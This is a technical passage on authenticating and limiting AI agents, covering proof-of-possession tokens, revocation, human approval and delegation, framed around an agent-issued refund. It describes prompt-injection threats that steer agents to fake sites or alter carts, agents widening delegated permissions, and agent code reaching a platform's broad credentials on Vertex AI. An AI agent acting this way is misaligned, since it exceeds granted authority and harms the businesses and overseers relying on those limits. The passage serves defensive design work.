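**Mutual TLS.** TLS is the encryption protocol behind `https`. Normally only the server proves its identity, but in mutual TLS the client also presents a certificate and signs part of the handshake that opens the connection. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) describes putting the certificate's hash in the token. The service rejects the request if that hash doesn't match the certificate on the connection.

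Of the four methods, this one protects best against theft, and it suits programs inside one company's network. Between companies, though, a proxy or load balancer often ends the encrypted connection and opens another to the service, so the service sees the proxy's connection instead of the runtime's. The proxy can forward the certificate in a header, but the service must then trust the proxy and make sure nobody else can set that header. The handshake also happens before the service receives the token, so it must decide beforehand whether to ask for a client certificate. Campbell and colleagues expect many services to use a separate address for requests that need a certificate.

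**DPoP.** Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, move the proof from the connection into the request, so it survives a proxy. The `jkt` value in the refund attestation is meant for this scheme. Two minutes after the shop issues the attestation, the runtime could send this proof with the refund:

```
{
  "jti": "r7Kq2vXw9LmT4sBd",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://payments.example/refunds",
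  "iat": 1796464920,
  "ath": "Vh3nQ8sYx0KfLr6TzBc1mWd9uGaEj5oPiR2vXk7NtJw"
}
```

The proof contains the request's method (`htm`), its address (`htu`) and a hash of the attestation (`ath`), but not the amount. Someone who intercepts the request can therefore change €80 to €100 and the proof will still verify, although the attestation's limit rules out €101.

To stop a proof from being used twice, the service has to remember its `jti` for as long as it would still accept the proof. In *DPoP & resource leaks*, a discussion from the work on a high-security profile of OAuth, a participant points out that a nonce, a random value that the service supplies, does not prevent reuse by itself. It helps stop malicious code with brief access to the runtime's key from preparing proofs dated in the future and using them after it has lost that access.

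**WIMSE proof tokens.** *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) adapts DPoP to programs that hold a WIMSE identity token, a signed statement of a program's name and public key. The proof contains the recipient, an expiry time, an identifier and a hash of the identity token. It is simple and also works outside the web, for example in message queues. However, its protection is weak, and Campbell and Schwenkschuster warn that it does not protect against an actively malicious intermediary.

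The August 2026 draft puts the proof in the request's `Authorization` header, which can carry only one credential. An OAuth access token normally goes there, so the shop could not send this proof in that header alongside its refund attestation. Campbell and Schwenkschuster let tokens with authorization context travel in separate headers, and the proof then includes hashes of those tokens.

**HTTP message signatures.** *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) describes the scheme that covers the most of the request. The runtime hashes the content and signs the hash along with the method, path, query and identity token. It signs a separate field for the intended recipient instead of the host name, because proxies often rewrite the host name. Verification fails if a proxy changes the amount or even reformats the path.

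An exact copy of a request can still work, because Salowey and Sheffer recommend that services reject repeated requests but do not require a company's servers to share their records of past requests. In the refund example, the running total for each attestation would stop a second €80 refund, but a €40 refund could go through twice.

The scheme can also protect replies. Without a signed reply, a hostile proxy could discard the refund request and tell the runtime that the request had succeeded. To prevent this, the runtime can require a signed reply, and must then reject an unsigned one.

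Message signatures are the best technical fit for a refund that passes through other companies' proxies, because the amount needs protection as much as the URL does. DPoP is easier to add to an existing OAuth service and is adequate if both sides trust every proxy on the way.

### Google Cloud's Agent Identity

Google Cloud offers much of this as a product. When a customer deploys an agent, Google assigns it a certificate that lasts 24 hours and a SPIFFE name derived from the resource that hosts the agent. Google renews the certificate automatically and binds the agent's access tokens for Google services to it. By default, the agent calls these services over mutual TLS.

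Customers can also route an agent's traffic through Agent Gateway, a checkpoint that applies access rules. The mutual TLS connection ends at the gateway, so Google needs another proof for traffic between the gateway and its services. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes an unusual use of DPoP for this purpose. At deployment, the platform creates a key pair for the agent's identity and puts an encrypted first proof inside the agent's token. When the agent makes a call, the gateway arranges a second proof, and Google's services check that the same private key produced both. Google's identity system manages this key, which is better than keeping it in the agent's own program.

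The binding mainly protects against someone using a token outside the agent's runtime. Google describes stolen tokens as useless outside their trusted runtime, but a script the model starts inside the agent's container is already inside that runtime. Customers can also turn off enforcement with one setting, for instance to share tokens between agents.

For services outside Google, a credential store keeps users' OAuth tokens and the API keys that some services still require. The agent uses its SPIFFE identity to retrieve them. An agent that retrieves an API key has a reusable secret in its own program, however well Google protects the agent's certificate. In September 2026, Google Cloud documented a stricter arrangement for agents that use the gateway with Gemini Enterprise, its agent product for companies. The gateway decrypts users' credentials itself, "ensuring that the agent can never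 access the raw credential". The current documentation no longer includes this statement, so customers who depend on the protection should ask Google whether it still exists.

Like SPIRE, Agent Identity establishes who is calling. Administrators grant permissions to the agent's name in Google's access policies. These permissions remain until someone removes them, even after the agent is gone. A replacement agent gets a new name and none of the old agent's permissions. But a standing grant is far broader than permission to refund €100 on one order within five minutes, so a customer who wants such limits has to add them.

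### The platform's own credentials on Vertex AI

A hosting platform can leave broad credentials within an agent's reach even when the agent's own identity carries few permissions. In 2026, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this problem on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and hosting AI. *Double Agents* reports that code inside a hosted agent could obtain the credentials of a Google-managed account that the platform used to run the agent.

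That account had wide permissions by default. With its credentials, the researchers could read all the stored data in the customer's cloud project and download Google software that ordinary customers cannot access. The credentials also listed Gmail, Calendar and Drive among the services they could be used for, but access to those needed a second permission, which Google does not grant by default.

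The test shows that little separated the agent's code from the platform's credentials. The researchers built and deployed the malicious agent themselves, so the test does not show that an outsider could have taken over somebody else's agent. However, a ready-made agent from a stranger, or a compromised tool inside a legitimate agent, could have had the same access.

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and how. It recommended that customers replace the default account with their own, giving it only the permissions the agent needs, and it has since changed the deployment process. According to Unit 42, Google also confirmed that the default account could not alter the software images that other customers' agents run on. An account with fewer permissions greatly limits the damage from a stolen credential, but code in the agent may still be able to obtain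 the credential. Customers who keep the default account need to check its permissions themselves.

### Signed requests from web agents

Many agents visit websites that have no authorization server and no relationship with the agents' operators. Web Bot Auth, a proposal that engineers at Cloudflare and Google brought to the IETF in 2025, lets such a site identify an agent's operator. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests with HTTP message signatures that year.

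The operator publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its website. For each request, the operator's systems sign at least the name of the site the agent is visiting, a creation time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. A request header can point to the operator's website. The visited site fetches the public key and verifies the signature. Without a signature, the site could only go by the name a visiting program gives itself, which anyone can copy, or by lists of network addresses, which change.

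The minimum signature covers less than Salowey and Sheffer's. If an operator signs only the site's name, anyone who copies the signature can reuse it for other pages on that site until it expires, unless the site rejects repeated nonces.

A valid signature identifies the operator, but not the person the agent works for or what that person has allowed. Services can use it for decisions that depend on the operator, such as whether to admit an agent, how many requests to accept from it, and whom to contact when it misbehaves.

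### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design from November 2026, combines key isolation, permission and human approval. It is modelled on the passkey, a key pair that a person's phone or laptop creates for one website and protects with a fingerprint or PIN. When someone logs in with a passkey, the browser identifies the site requesting the signature, so a fake site can't obtain a signature that the real one would accept, even if it fools the person.

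In the agent version, the runtime plays the browser's role. It reads the service's address from the live encrypted connection, so the model can request an action but cannot choose which site the signature is valid for. If a planted instruction sends the support agent to a fake payments site, there is no key for that site, so the runtime cannot sign.

A separate program, the authenticator, holds the keys and decides whether to sign. The design has four kinds of key:

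| Key | Who holds it | Purpose | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The person's phone or laptop, as an ordinary passkey | Signs permissions and individual approvals | Long |
| Authenticator identity key | The authenticator's secure hardware | Identifies the authenticator | As long as the device or cloud environment |
| Agent credential key | The authenticator's secure hardware, one for each agent and service | Signs the agent's requests | Until the permission ends, or for one task in the cloud |
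| Evidence key | The authenticator's secure hardware, apart from the credential keys | Signs a record of each action | Replaced regularly |

The permission is a mandate that the approver signs. It identifies the agent's key by its hash and lists the allowed services and actions, as well as the actions that need fresh approval. It also states whether the agent may pass on part of its permission, how well the hardware must protect the agent's key, and when the mandate expires. A passkey normally signs a random challenge from a website. The design uses the mandate's hash as the challenge, so existing passkeys can sign mandates without changes.

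Suppose the supervisor's mandate allows refunds of up to €100 and requires approval above €50. An €80 refund would work like this:

1. The agent asks for the refund. The runtime connects to the payments service and reads its address from the connection.
2. The service sends a random challenge.
3. The authenticator checks that the mandate is still valid and covers this service and action, and that the hardware still meets the required level.
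4. Because €80 is above €50, the authenticator sends a summary of this refund to the supervisor's phone.
5. The supervisor approves. The passkey signs the hash of a record that contains the action, the service's address, the challenge, the mandate's hash and a counter, so nobody can reuse the approval for another refund.
6. The authenticator signs the record with the agent's key for this service and sends both signatures.
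7. The service checks everything and issues a short-lived DPoP token.

For a €30 refund, the authenticator would skip steps 4 and 5 and sign on the strength of the mandate.

Hardware makers describe their security in different formats, so the authenticator translates their evidence into four assurance levels that a service can use in its rules:

- **AL0:** software alone holds the keys.
- **AL1:** the keys are in the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud identity.
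- **AL2:** dedicated secure hardware holds the keys, but nothing isolates the rest of the machine.
- **AL3:** a trusted execution environment isolates both the keys and the agent's code, and provides evidence of which runtime is in use.

For example, a software registry could require AL2 and human approval before an agent publishes a package. Ganesan expects that a developer's laptop will typically reach AL2. If a service accepts only old-style tokens, the authenticator can obtain one through an intermediary and keep it away from the model, but the authenticator then reports AL1 at most.

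The authenticator also records each action it signs or refuses. Every record contains the hash of the previous one, and each signed request includes the latest hash, so the services have evidence if anyone later rewrites the log. An administrator can stop the authenticator, but this leaves a gap in the log.

Ganesan has not fully built the system and reports no measurements. The security argument is informal, and a mathematical model of the protocol is still to come. Ganesan estimates, without having tested it, that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents in the paper and contained the other two.

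The service treats a counter that fails to increase as a sign that somebody has cloned the key, and revokes the credential. An agent that sends several requests at once could trigger this by accident if the requests arrive out of order. This problem may appear only once the system is in use.

The weakest point is the laptop, where many coding agents run. The hardware prevents anyone from copying the key, but most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process asked for a signature. The authenticator tries to sign only for processes it started, but relies on ordinary software to recognise them. Malware with administrator rights can defeat this check and request any signature that the mandate allows without fresh approval.

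## Setting the expiry and withdrawing permission early

Malware that can get signatures from an agent's key can keep getting them until the permission ends. An expiry time ends the permission even if nobody notices the attack, and the service needs only a clock to enforce it. Shorter lifetimes leave an attacker less time, but the issuer has to sign more tokens, and agents stop working sooner when the issuer is down.

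### What a shorter lifetime gains and costs

Let *T* be the lifetime of a token and *δ* the clock error that the service tolerates. A thief who steals the token at a random moment in its lifetime can use it for *T*/2 + *δ* on average. At worst, the thief steals it just after issue and can use it for *T* + *δ*. For the five-minute refund attestation, the average is two and a half minutes with no clock allowance and five and a half minutes with a three-minute allowance, so short lifetimes protect much less without accurate clocks.

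How much a thief can take in that time depends on the scope. The refund attestation caps refunds on order 4711 at €100, which an attacker who controls the runtime can spend in one request, so cutting the lifetime from an hour to five minutes barely helps. If the shop had instead issued the broad scope `refunds:write`, and the payments service carried out one €100 refund per second, the average theft would cost €15,000 with a five-minute token and €180,000 with a one-hour token, with no clock allowance.

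Expiry prevents the agent from using an old approval after circumstances change, even if the approval's scope is tight. If the shop sends the customer a replacement in the afternoon, the agent can't also pay a refund under the morning's expired attestation. But expiry usually stops only new requests. If a service checks the attestation only once, when it accepts a bulk refund job at 10:04, the job may still be paying customers at noon, after the attestation has expired.

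The main drawback of short-lived tokens is that the issuer has to issue more of them. If *N* agents each hold one token at all times and each token lasts *T* seconds, the issuer signs *N*/*T* tokens a second. For 10,000 agents, that is about 33 a second with five-minute tokens and about 3 with one-hour tokens. If each agent uses three services and needs a token for each, the five-minute figure rises to 100. A server can easily sign that many, but it may also have to check the runtime, look up the approval and write a log entry for each token.

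If agents renew at the last moment and the issuer is down for four minutes, 80% of agents with five-minute tokens lose their permission, compared with 7% of those with one-hour tokens. Renewing halfway through a token's lifetime prevents interruptions from outages shorter than half that lifetime, but doubles the issuance rate.

### Four ways to end a permission

Suppose the supervisor discovers at 10:01 that the complaint about order 4711 is fraudulent, but the refund attestation is valid until 10:05. The shop can wait for the attestation to expire or withdraw it early. The payments service can learn of a withdrawal by introspection, from a published status list or from a pushed signal. The loads below are calculated for 10,000 agents that each send a request every ten seconds, spread over 100 services.

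| Method | Delay | Load on the issuer | If the issuer is unreachable | What the issuer learns about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry of five-minute tokens | Up to five minutes plus the clock allowance | 33 issuances a second | Tokens work until they expire, then agents stop | When the user's agent asks for permission, and for which service |
| Introspection | None, or up to a minute with a one-minute cache | 1,000 queries a second, or 167 with the cache | The service must refuse requests or accept the risk | When and where the agent uses the permission |
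| Status list, updated every minute | About one to two minutes | Fewer than 2 downloads a second | The service uses its copy until the list expires, then refuses | Which services download the list, but not whose token they are checking |
| Pushed signals | Usually seconds, with no guarantee | One message per withdrawal to each service concerned | Withdrawals do not arrive, and tokens keep working | Which users a service wants to hear about |

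With **introspection**, the service queries the issuer about the token, which can be a signed JWT or an opaque string. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) makes the authorization server responsible for every check that applies, including expiry, revocation, the signature and whether this service may accept the token. The server must also authenticate the services that query it, or an attacker could try possible tokens until one worked.

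A service can cache the answers to reduce the load, but a revoked token then keeps working until the cached answer expires. Richer suggests turning caching off in highly sensitive environments. This is reasonable for refunds because a payments service can handle one extra query before it sends money.

A **status list** covers many tokens at once. Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, describe a method that was awaiting publication as an IETF standard in November 2026. It works as follows:

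1. The issuer assigns each attestation a position in a list and writes the position and the list's web address into a `status` claim.
2. The list has one bit for each attestation, 0 for valid and 1 for revoked. With two bits, the issuer can also mark an attestation as suspended.
3. The issuer compresses, signs and publishes the list.
4. The service downloads the list and keeps a copy. For each request, it first checks the attestation's signature and expiry, then looks up its status.

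The lists are small. According to Looker and colleagues, the compressed data for a million tokens takes 13.7 KB if 1% of them are revoked, while a compressed list of the revoked tokens' identifiers would take about 158 KB. But short lifetimes use up positions quickly. Ten thousand agents with five-minute tokens need 2.88 million positions a day, nearly all for tokens that have already expired.

The delay depends on how often the issuer updates the list and when services download it. Looker and colleagues recommend that a service keep its copy for a set time from the download, which spreads the load. Suppose the issuer replaces the list every minute and services keep each copy for one minute. If a service downloads the list just before it is replaced, nearly two minutes can pass before the service sees a withdrawal. Counting the minute from when the issuer signed the list reduces that delay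 to about one minute. A sample list in the specification has an update interval of 12 hours, which would be too long for withdrawing a refund permission that lasts five minutes.

When a service downloads the list, the issuer sees the download but not which token the service is checking. A dishonest issuer could find out by giving every token its own list or web address. Two services that receive the same token can also recognise it by its position in the list. A service that remembers the position can keep checking the token's status, for example to find out whether an employer has suspended someone.

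If a service can't establish a token's status, Looker and colleagues recommend that it reject the token. *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) makes rejection mandatory and requires logs to distinguish a failed check from an outage. Rejecting the token is safer for payments, but it lets anyone who can block access to the status list for long enough stop every agent that depends on it. Because the list is signed, the issuer can reduce this risk by having other companies host copies.

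With **pushed signals**, the issuer notifies the service of a withdrawal without being asked. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which writes standards for online identity, approved the Shared Signals Framework and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) as final specifications in September 2025. The framework defines how a service subscribes to signed messages about particular users, devices or sessions, and CAEP defines what the messages mean.

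*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) includes messages for reporting that a session has been revoked or that somebody's risk level has changed, but none specifically for withdrawing one access token. The closest is "token claims change", which can identify a token by its `jti` and give new values for its claims, so the shop could in principle lower the refund limit to zero. But the *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (OpenID Foundation, 2026), a draft of the minimum that compatible products should support, has no use case for this message, so the shop and the payments service would have to agree on it themselves.

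In several of Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's examples, the issuer creates the message 168 seconds after the event it reports. The numbers are only illustrative, but a delay that long would last more than half the lifetime of a five-minute attestation.

A service that relies on pushed signals can easily mistake a broken connection for a day with no signals. The framework from the OpenID Foundation (2025) lets the service request a test message to check the connection. An issuer may also pause a stream and discard some of the messages it was holding, and it need not send messages about every user a service asks about. A payments service that relies on signals should therefore test the connection regularly and switch to introspection when a test fails.

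When a service subscribes to messages about a person, the issuer learns that the service is interested in that person. In the refund example, the issuer learns little from this because it already named the payments service as the attestation's audience. The payments service may learn more from the messages, for instance that someone found the supervisor's password in a data breach.

### Tasks that run for hours or days

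Suppose the supervisor asks the agent to work through a backlog of complaints from 10:00 to 18:00. If the agent used one eight-hour token, a thief who stole it would have four hours to use it, on average. If tokens lasted five minutes, the runtime would need 96 for each service, and the supervisor can't approve each one.

In OAuth, the runtime usually renews access tokens with a refresh token, a second credential that it exchanges for new ones without involving the supervisor again. The refresh token never goes to the payments service, so it has fewer chances to leak. But if it lasts 30 days and works for whoever holds it, a thief can use it to get new five-minute access tokens for up to 30 days, so their short lifetime gives little protection.

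Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, therefore requires refresh tokens for agents to be key-bound and to change at every use. A renewal would work like this:

1. The runtime sends its refresh token with proof that it holds the matching private key.
2. The issuer checks both, and checks that the supervisor's approval still stands.
3. The issuer cancels this refresh token and returns a new one along with a new access token. Neither can widen the permission or extend it past 18:00.

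Replacing the refresh token at every use can expose a theft. If a thief with a copied token and access to the key renews first, the runtime will next try to renew with a token that the issuer has already cancelled. The issuer can then revoke every token that came from the same approval. However, if the runtime has finished its work and doesn't renew again, the theft goes unnoticed.

If the issuer's reply in step 3 gets lost, the runtime tries again with the cancelled token, which can look the same as a theft, and an unattended job may stop for hours. Kumar allows a limited remedy. The runtime sends a random recovery key with the request and repeats it on the retry, and the issuer returns the tokens it has already created. Kumar recommends allowing this for at most 300 seconds, and only while nobody has used the new refresh token. The draft doesn't standardise how the runtime sends the recovery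 key, so the remedy may not work if the runtime and issuer come from different makers.

Renewal is also the time to check the runtime again. Coetzee adds the rule that a token must not outlive the evidence on which the issuer based it. If *t* is the present time, *E* the expiry of the evidence about the runtime and *A* the end of the supervisor's approval, the new token's expiry has to satisfy:

exp ≤ min(*t* + *T*, *E*, *A*)

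If the runtime renews at 14:57 with evidence that expires at 15:00, it gets a three-minute token instead of a five-minute one. Without this rule, a runtime could obtain a day-long token a minute before its evidence expired and keep using that token after the runtime could no longer pass the check. Coetzee also requires the issuer to reject evidence with no expiry time, and lets the issuer demand fresher evidence for riskier actions. The shop could accept hour-old evidence for reading complaints but require evidence less than a minute old for refunds.

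An attacker who controls the runtime's software and still passes the check can renew for as long as the runtime can. The approval's 18:00 end therefore limits this attacker far more than the five-minute lifetime does.

### Can short lifetimes replace revocation?

Kasselman and colleagues call short-lived credentials "an alternative to explicit revocation mechanisms" that is simpler to manage in large automated systems. To stop an agent, the issuer refuses to renew its token, and the current one soon expires. The issuer doesn't have to publish revocation lists or rely on messages that could be lost. But the draft still requires any party that receives notice of a revocation to enforce it "without undue delay" and to stop using cached tokens that are no longer valid. Subscribing to these notices is optional, and the draft doesn't specify how short a token's lifetime must be to make revocation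 unnecessary.

Looker and colleagues consider revocation essential to most identity systems and object that constant reissuing burdens the issuer. For single actions, Coetzee's design uses tokens that last seconds, but it still supports status lists, partly because those tokens derive from longer-lasting permissions. Agents also work fast enough to do a great deal of damage before a short-lived token expires. The attack on the TanStack software packages took six minutes, about as long as one of the refund tokens lasts.

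How much revocation adds depends on how quickly somebody notices the theft. Let *D* be the time from the theft until the service learns of the withdrawal, including the time it takes to detect the theft. If the theft happens at a random moment and *D* is shorter than *T*, revocation shortens the thief's access by an average of

(*T* − *D*)² / (2*T*)

If revocation takes effect two minutes after a theft, it cuts on average 28 minutes from the 30 that a thief would otherwise have with a one-hour token. With a five-minute token, it cuts 54 seconds from two and a half minutes, or 6 seconds if the delay is four minutes. People rarely notice a stolen token within four minutes, though an automatic fraud monitor might.

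Kasselman and colleagues are therefore right about five-minute tokens in most cases, as long as the issuer can refuse to renew them. Refusing renewal is a form of revocation, so the issuer still needs a record of withdrawn approvals. With one-hour tokens, services need a way to learn about withdrawals. The issuer needs to be able to revoke refresh tokens and mandates that last for days, along with any permission the agent has passed on to other agents. For large payments, introspection is worth using even with five-minute tokens, since a single request can do all the damage.

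### Suggested lifetimes

The right lifetime for an attestation depends on how much harm the agent could do before expiry, whether anyone could undo the harm, and how long the work takes. Little published guidance covers specific lifetimes, so most of the figures below are based on the author's reasoning.

| Permission | Suggested lifetime | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One large payment, deletion or software release | Seconds, issued just before the action | Coetzee recommends an expiry "on the order of seconds" for single-action tokens |
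| A small refund with a fixed cap | 5 minutes | Author's reasoning: the agent has time to retry, and the cap limits the loss |
| Reading personal or confidential data | 5 minutes | Author's reasoning: nobody can take back data that an attacker has copied |
| Changing records that the service can restore | 15 minutes | Author's reasoning: the service can undo the damage, but repairs take work |
| Reading low-risk data | 1 hour | Author's reasoning: misuse does little harm, and 10,000 agents need only about 3 issuances a second |
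| Refresh token for a long task | The approved length of the task, up to one working day | Author's reasoning: a person should look again before the next day's work. Kumar requires key binding and a new token at each use |

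## Tying the permission to a person and passing part of it on

A short lifetime limits how long an agent can use a permission, but it does not show that anybody approved it. The refund attestation has the supervisor's code in `sub`, and the payments service can verify that the shop's authorization server put it there. But the token would look the same whether the server got the supervisor's approval directly or relied on a runtime's report that the supervisor had agreed.

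### A click in the agent's own window

Many agents ask for approval before they act. The support agent's chat window might show "Refund €80 on order 4711?" above an Approve button. The supervisor's click goes to the agent's own program and doesn't reach the authorization server or the payments service. A faulty or hijacked program can therefore display €80 and request €100, or report a click that never happened. If the model wrote the question, a planted instruction may have influenced the wording, for example by making the model omit that the money goes to a new account.

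Such a button still catches honest mistakes, but it isn't authorization, because the service has no evidence of the approval beyond the runtime's own report. To count as authorization, the approval has to reach the issuer or the service through a channel that the agent can't write to or operate.

An agent working in its supervisor's logged-in browser can click Approve on the authorization server's genuine page. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a list of requirements for the IETF's WIMSE group, concludes that when an agent runs with the person's own credentials, no document can establish that someone other than the agent approved. The approval step therefore needs something the agent doesn't have, such as the supervisor's phone or fingerprint.

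### Consent recorded by an authorization server

The office manager used the authorization code flow for the toner order. In that flow, the service relies on the authorization server's record of the approval instead of a report from the runtime.

The flow needs a person in front of a browser. An agent that reaches a difficult complaint in the middle of the afternoon has nobody to redirect. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard, moves the question to the person's phone:

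1. The runtime sends the authorization server an identifier for the supervisor, the permission it wants and, optionally, a short message such as "Refund 4711".
2. The server returns a reference number for the request.
3. The server contacts an app on the supervisor's phone, which displays the request.
4. The supervisor approves, for example with a fingerprint.
5. The runtime collects the token by asking the server repeatedly or after a notification, or the server delivers it directly.

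The agent's machine takes no part in steps 3 and 4, so an agent that controls the supervisor's browser can't answer in the supervisor's place. However, the runtime writes the short message in step 1, so a compromised runtime could send "Refund €8" with a request for €100. The server should therefore generate the displayed amount from the permission and use the runtime's message only to help the supervisor recognise the request.

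CIBA also lets a runtime start a request at any time, and a supervisor who gets many requests may approve one out of habit. The standard includes an optional secret code to prevent unsolicited requests, but an unattended agent's runtime would have to store that code.

### An employer's approval

Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, let an employer approve access in place of the employee. The OAuth group has adopted this draft, known as ID-JAG. It is meant for applications that share an identity provider, the server through which a company's staff log in to all of them. If the shop's staff use one provider for both the helpdesk and the payments service, the runtime could get its permission like this:

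1. The supervisor logs in to the helpdesk, and the identity provider gives the helpdesk a signed statement of the login.
2. The runtime, as part of the helpdesk, sends this statement back to the provider and asks for access to the payments service.
3. The provider checks the request against the rules that the shop's administrators have written, and returns a signed grant.
4. The runtime presents the grant to the payments service's own authorization server. That server checks that the grant is meant for it and that the right application is presenting it, applies its own rules and issues an access token.

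No one ever asks the supervisor about the refund. The grant shows that the supervisor logged in and that the shop allows this application to act for the supervisor. It can include when and how the supervisor logged in. The provider may also accept a refresh token in step 2, so the runtime can keep getting new grants without another login.

This kind of approval can be right for work, because the money belongs to the shop and the supervisor's right to spend it comes from the shop. When two applications connect through ordinary OAuth, the identity provider doesn't see the connection, so administrators can't easily control it there. ID-JAG lets them refuse the connection centrally. But if the shop wants evidence that a supervisor considered order 4711, it has to ask for a separate approval.

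The draft leaves two gaps that matter for agents. It has an optional field for the acting party but doesn't define how servers should process it, so the payments service may learn which application is calling but not which agent. A short-lived grant can also lead to much longer access. In one example by Parecki and colleagues, a 300-second grant leads to a bearer token that lasts 86,400 seconds, or one day. The receiving server chooses the token's lifetime, so the shop has to agree on it with the payments company.

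### A mandate that the person signs

With a mandate, the person signs the terms with their own key, as in the Agent Authenticator. The service can then verify the approval directly instead of relying on an authorization server's record of it. It still has to know whose key it is, so a bank, employer or card issuer must have already linked the key to the person. If that link were wrong, every later signature would be misleading.

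Online payments are the main trial of this idea, since shops and banks already have to settle who authorised a disputed purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 supporting companies, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. In the launch version, the toner order would work like this if the office manager is present:

1. The agent puts together a cart with the supplier, with €140 of toner and a delivery address.
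2. The supplier signs the cart and so commits to the contents and price.
3. A trusted screen on the manager's device displays the cart, and the manager signs it with a key on that device. The result is a cart mandate.
4. The agent returns the cart mandate to the supplier. A separate payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether a person was present.

An agent that has read a planted instruction can't change the cart to ten cartons after step 3, because neither signature would match the changed cart. If the manager is away, the agent uses an intent mandate, which the manager signs in advance and which contains conditions and a plain-language description of the purchase. Somebody then has to decide whether a particular cart fits the description, because the manager signed only the mandate and not the cart itself.

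In March 2026, Mastercard published Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. It links the card issuer's statement about the cardholder's key, the limits the cardholder signs, and the agent's signed record of what it bought. It uses selective disclosure, so the shop and the card network each see only the parts they need. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, began work on standards for agent payments, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, which were both still company specifications. The long list of supporters doesn't show how many real purchases have used a signed mandate.

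| Evidence of approval | What the person does | What the service learns | Whom the service must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click in the agent's window | Clicks a button | Nothing beyond the runtime's word | The runtime |
| Authorization code | Logs in and approves on the server's page | The server recorded an approval | The authorization server |
| CIBA | Approves on a phone | The server recorded an approval | The authorization server and the phone app |
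| ID-JAG | Logs in | The employer allows this application to act for this person | The identity provider and its administrators |
| Signed mandate | Signs the terms | The person's key signed these terms | Whoever enrolled the key, and the device that displayed the terms |

### What the person read and what the key signed

A signature covers data rather than what the supervisor saw on the screen. If the data includes the text meant for display, the signature proves which text the software committed to, but not that the text reached the screen. Nothing can prove that the supervisor read and understood it. Reece distinguishes these properties and warns designers not to claim more than they have shown.

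A phone's passkey prompt typically shows which website is requesting a signature but not the amount, so the supervisor depends on some other program to display "€80" correctly. Secure Payment Confirmation, a specification from the web standards body W3C, reduces this dependence for card payments. The browser itself displays the payee and the amount, and includes both in the data that the key signs.

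Reece also includes a report on OASNT, an approval system that ties each approval to an action with three hashes. They cover the action and its arguments, the exact bytes displayed to the approver, and the individual request. If an attacker attaches the approval to another action, the check fails. But the hashes can't show that the displayed words describe the action well. An approver could see "Refund the customer" when the action is a transfer to a new account, and the hashes wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

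Agents can also interpret the user's words more broadly after the approval. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example token for which the user confirmed the sentence "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart". The agents then passed on permission for inventory operations as well. The token records this as a "medium" expansion of what the user said. An auditor can find the expansion afterwards, but the record doesn't stop the service from acting on it.

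An approval for one refund should also work only once. Reece adds that the service must not use up the approval until it accepts the matching request. Otherwise, an attacker could use up the supervisor's approval for €80 by sending a request for €80.01, which the service would refuse. This would look like correct behaviour in the logs, and the supervisor would have to keep approving the same refund.

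### The rule for passing on a permission

The support agent might hand the refund to a billing agent, a separate program with its own runtime. If it also hands over its own credentials, the billing agent gets all of the support agent's permissions. Attenuation lets the support agent pass on a narrower permission instead.

Let *p* be the parent permission and *c* the child. *A* is the set of requests that a permission allows, *U* the set of services that should accept it, *e* its expiry time, and *r* the number of further times that agents may pass it on. The child is valid if

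*A*(*c*) ⊆ *A*(*p*)

*U*(*c*) ⊆ *U*(*p*)

*e*(*c*) ≤ *e*(*p*)

*r*(*c*) ≤ *r*(*p*) − 1

If this holds at every step, the last agent in the chain can't have more authority than the first.

The condition on *A* is the hard one to check because nobody can list every possible request. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), an individual's draft for the OAuth group, compares the limits field by field instead. A child's maximum must not exceed its parent's. Its list of allowed values must be a subset of the parent's, and its list of forbidden values must include all of the parent's. The service rejects any combination that the rules don't mention.

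Limits written as small programs are much harder to compare. The first version of the draft, from March 2026, still allowed them, and Niyikiza described the danger there. If the parent's limit is `amount < 10000`, an attacker could write this child:

```
(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000
```

It begins with the parent's condition, so a naive check accepts it. But `&&` (and) binds more tightly than `||` (or), so the whole expression is true for any amount below 1,000,000. The March version addressed this with strict rules about brackets. The June version dropped programs from its basic set of limits, which seems wise for a format that many companies must check the same way.

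The example token by Liu and colleagues has a related problem. One agent's rule allows the actions `cart_op` and `inventory_op`, and the next agent's rule allows `inventory_check`. Taken literally, the second rule permits an action that the first does not, though a person would read the second rule as narrower.

Drafts also treat the other conditions loosely. Niyikiza's tokens contain no audience. The runtime can name one in the proof it signs for each request, but the draft makes this optional, so *U* can't shrink along the chain. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) requires an audience in every token but doesn't list the audience among the things a service compares between parent and child tokens.

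The limit on further hand-overs exists because each one adds an agent whose choices the service depends on. A misled agent in the middle of the chain can obey the subset rule and still do harm. If the permission it received allows refunds on orders 4711 and 4712, it can pass on a valid permission for the wrong order. Asor suggests a low limit, such as 5.

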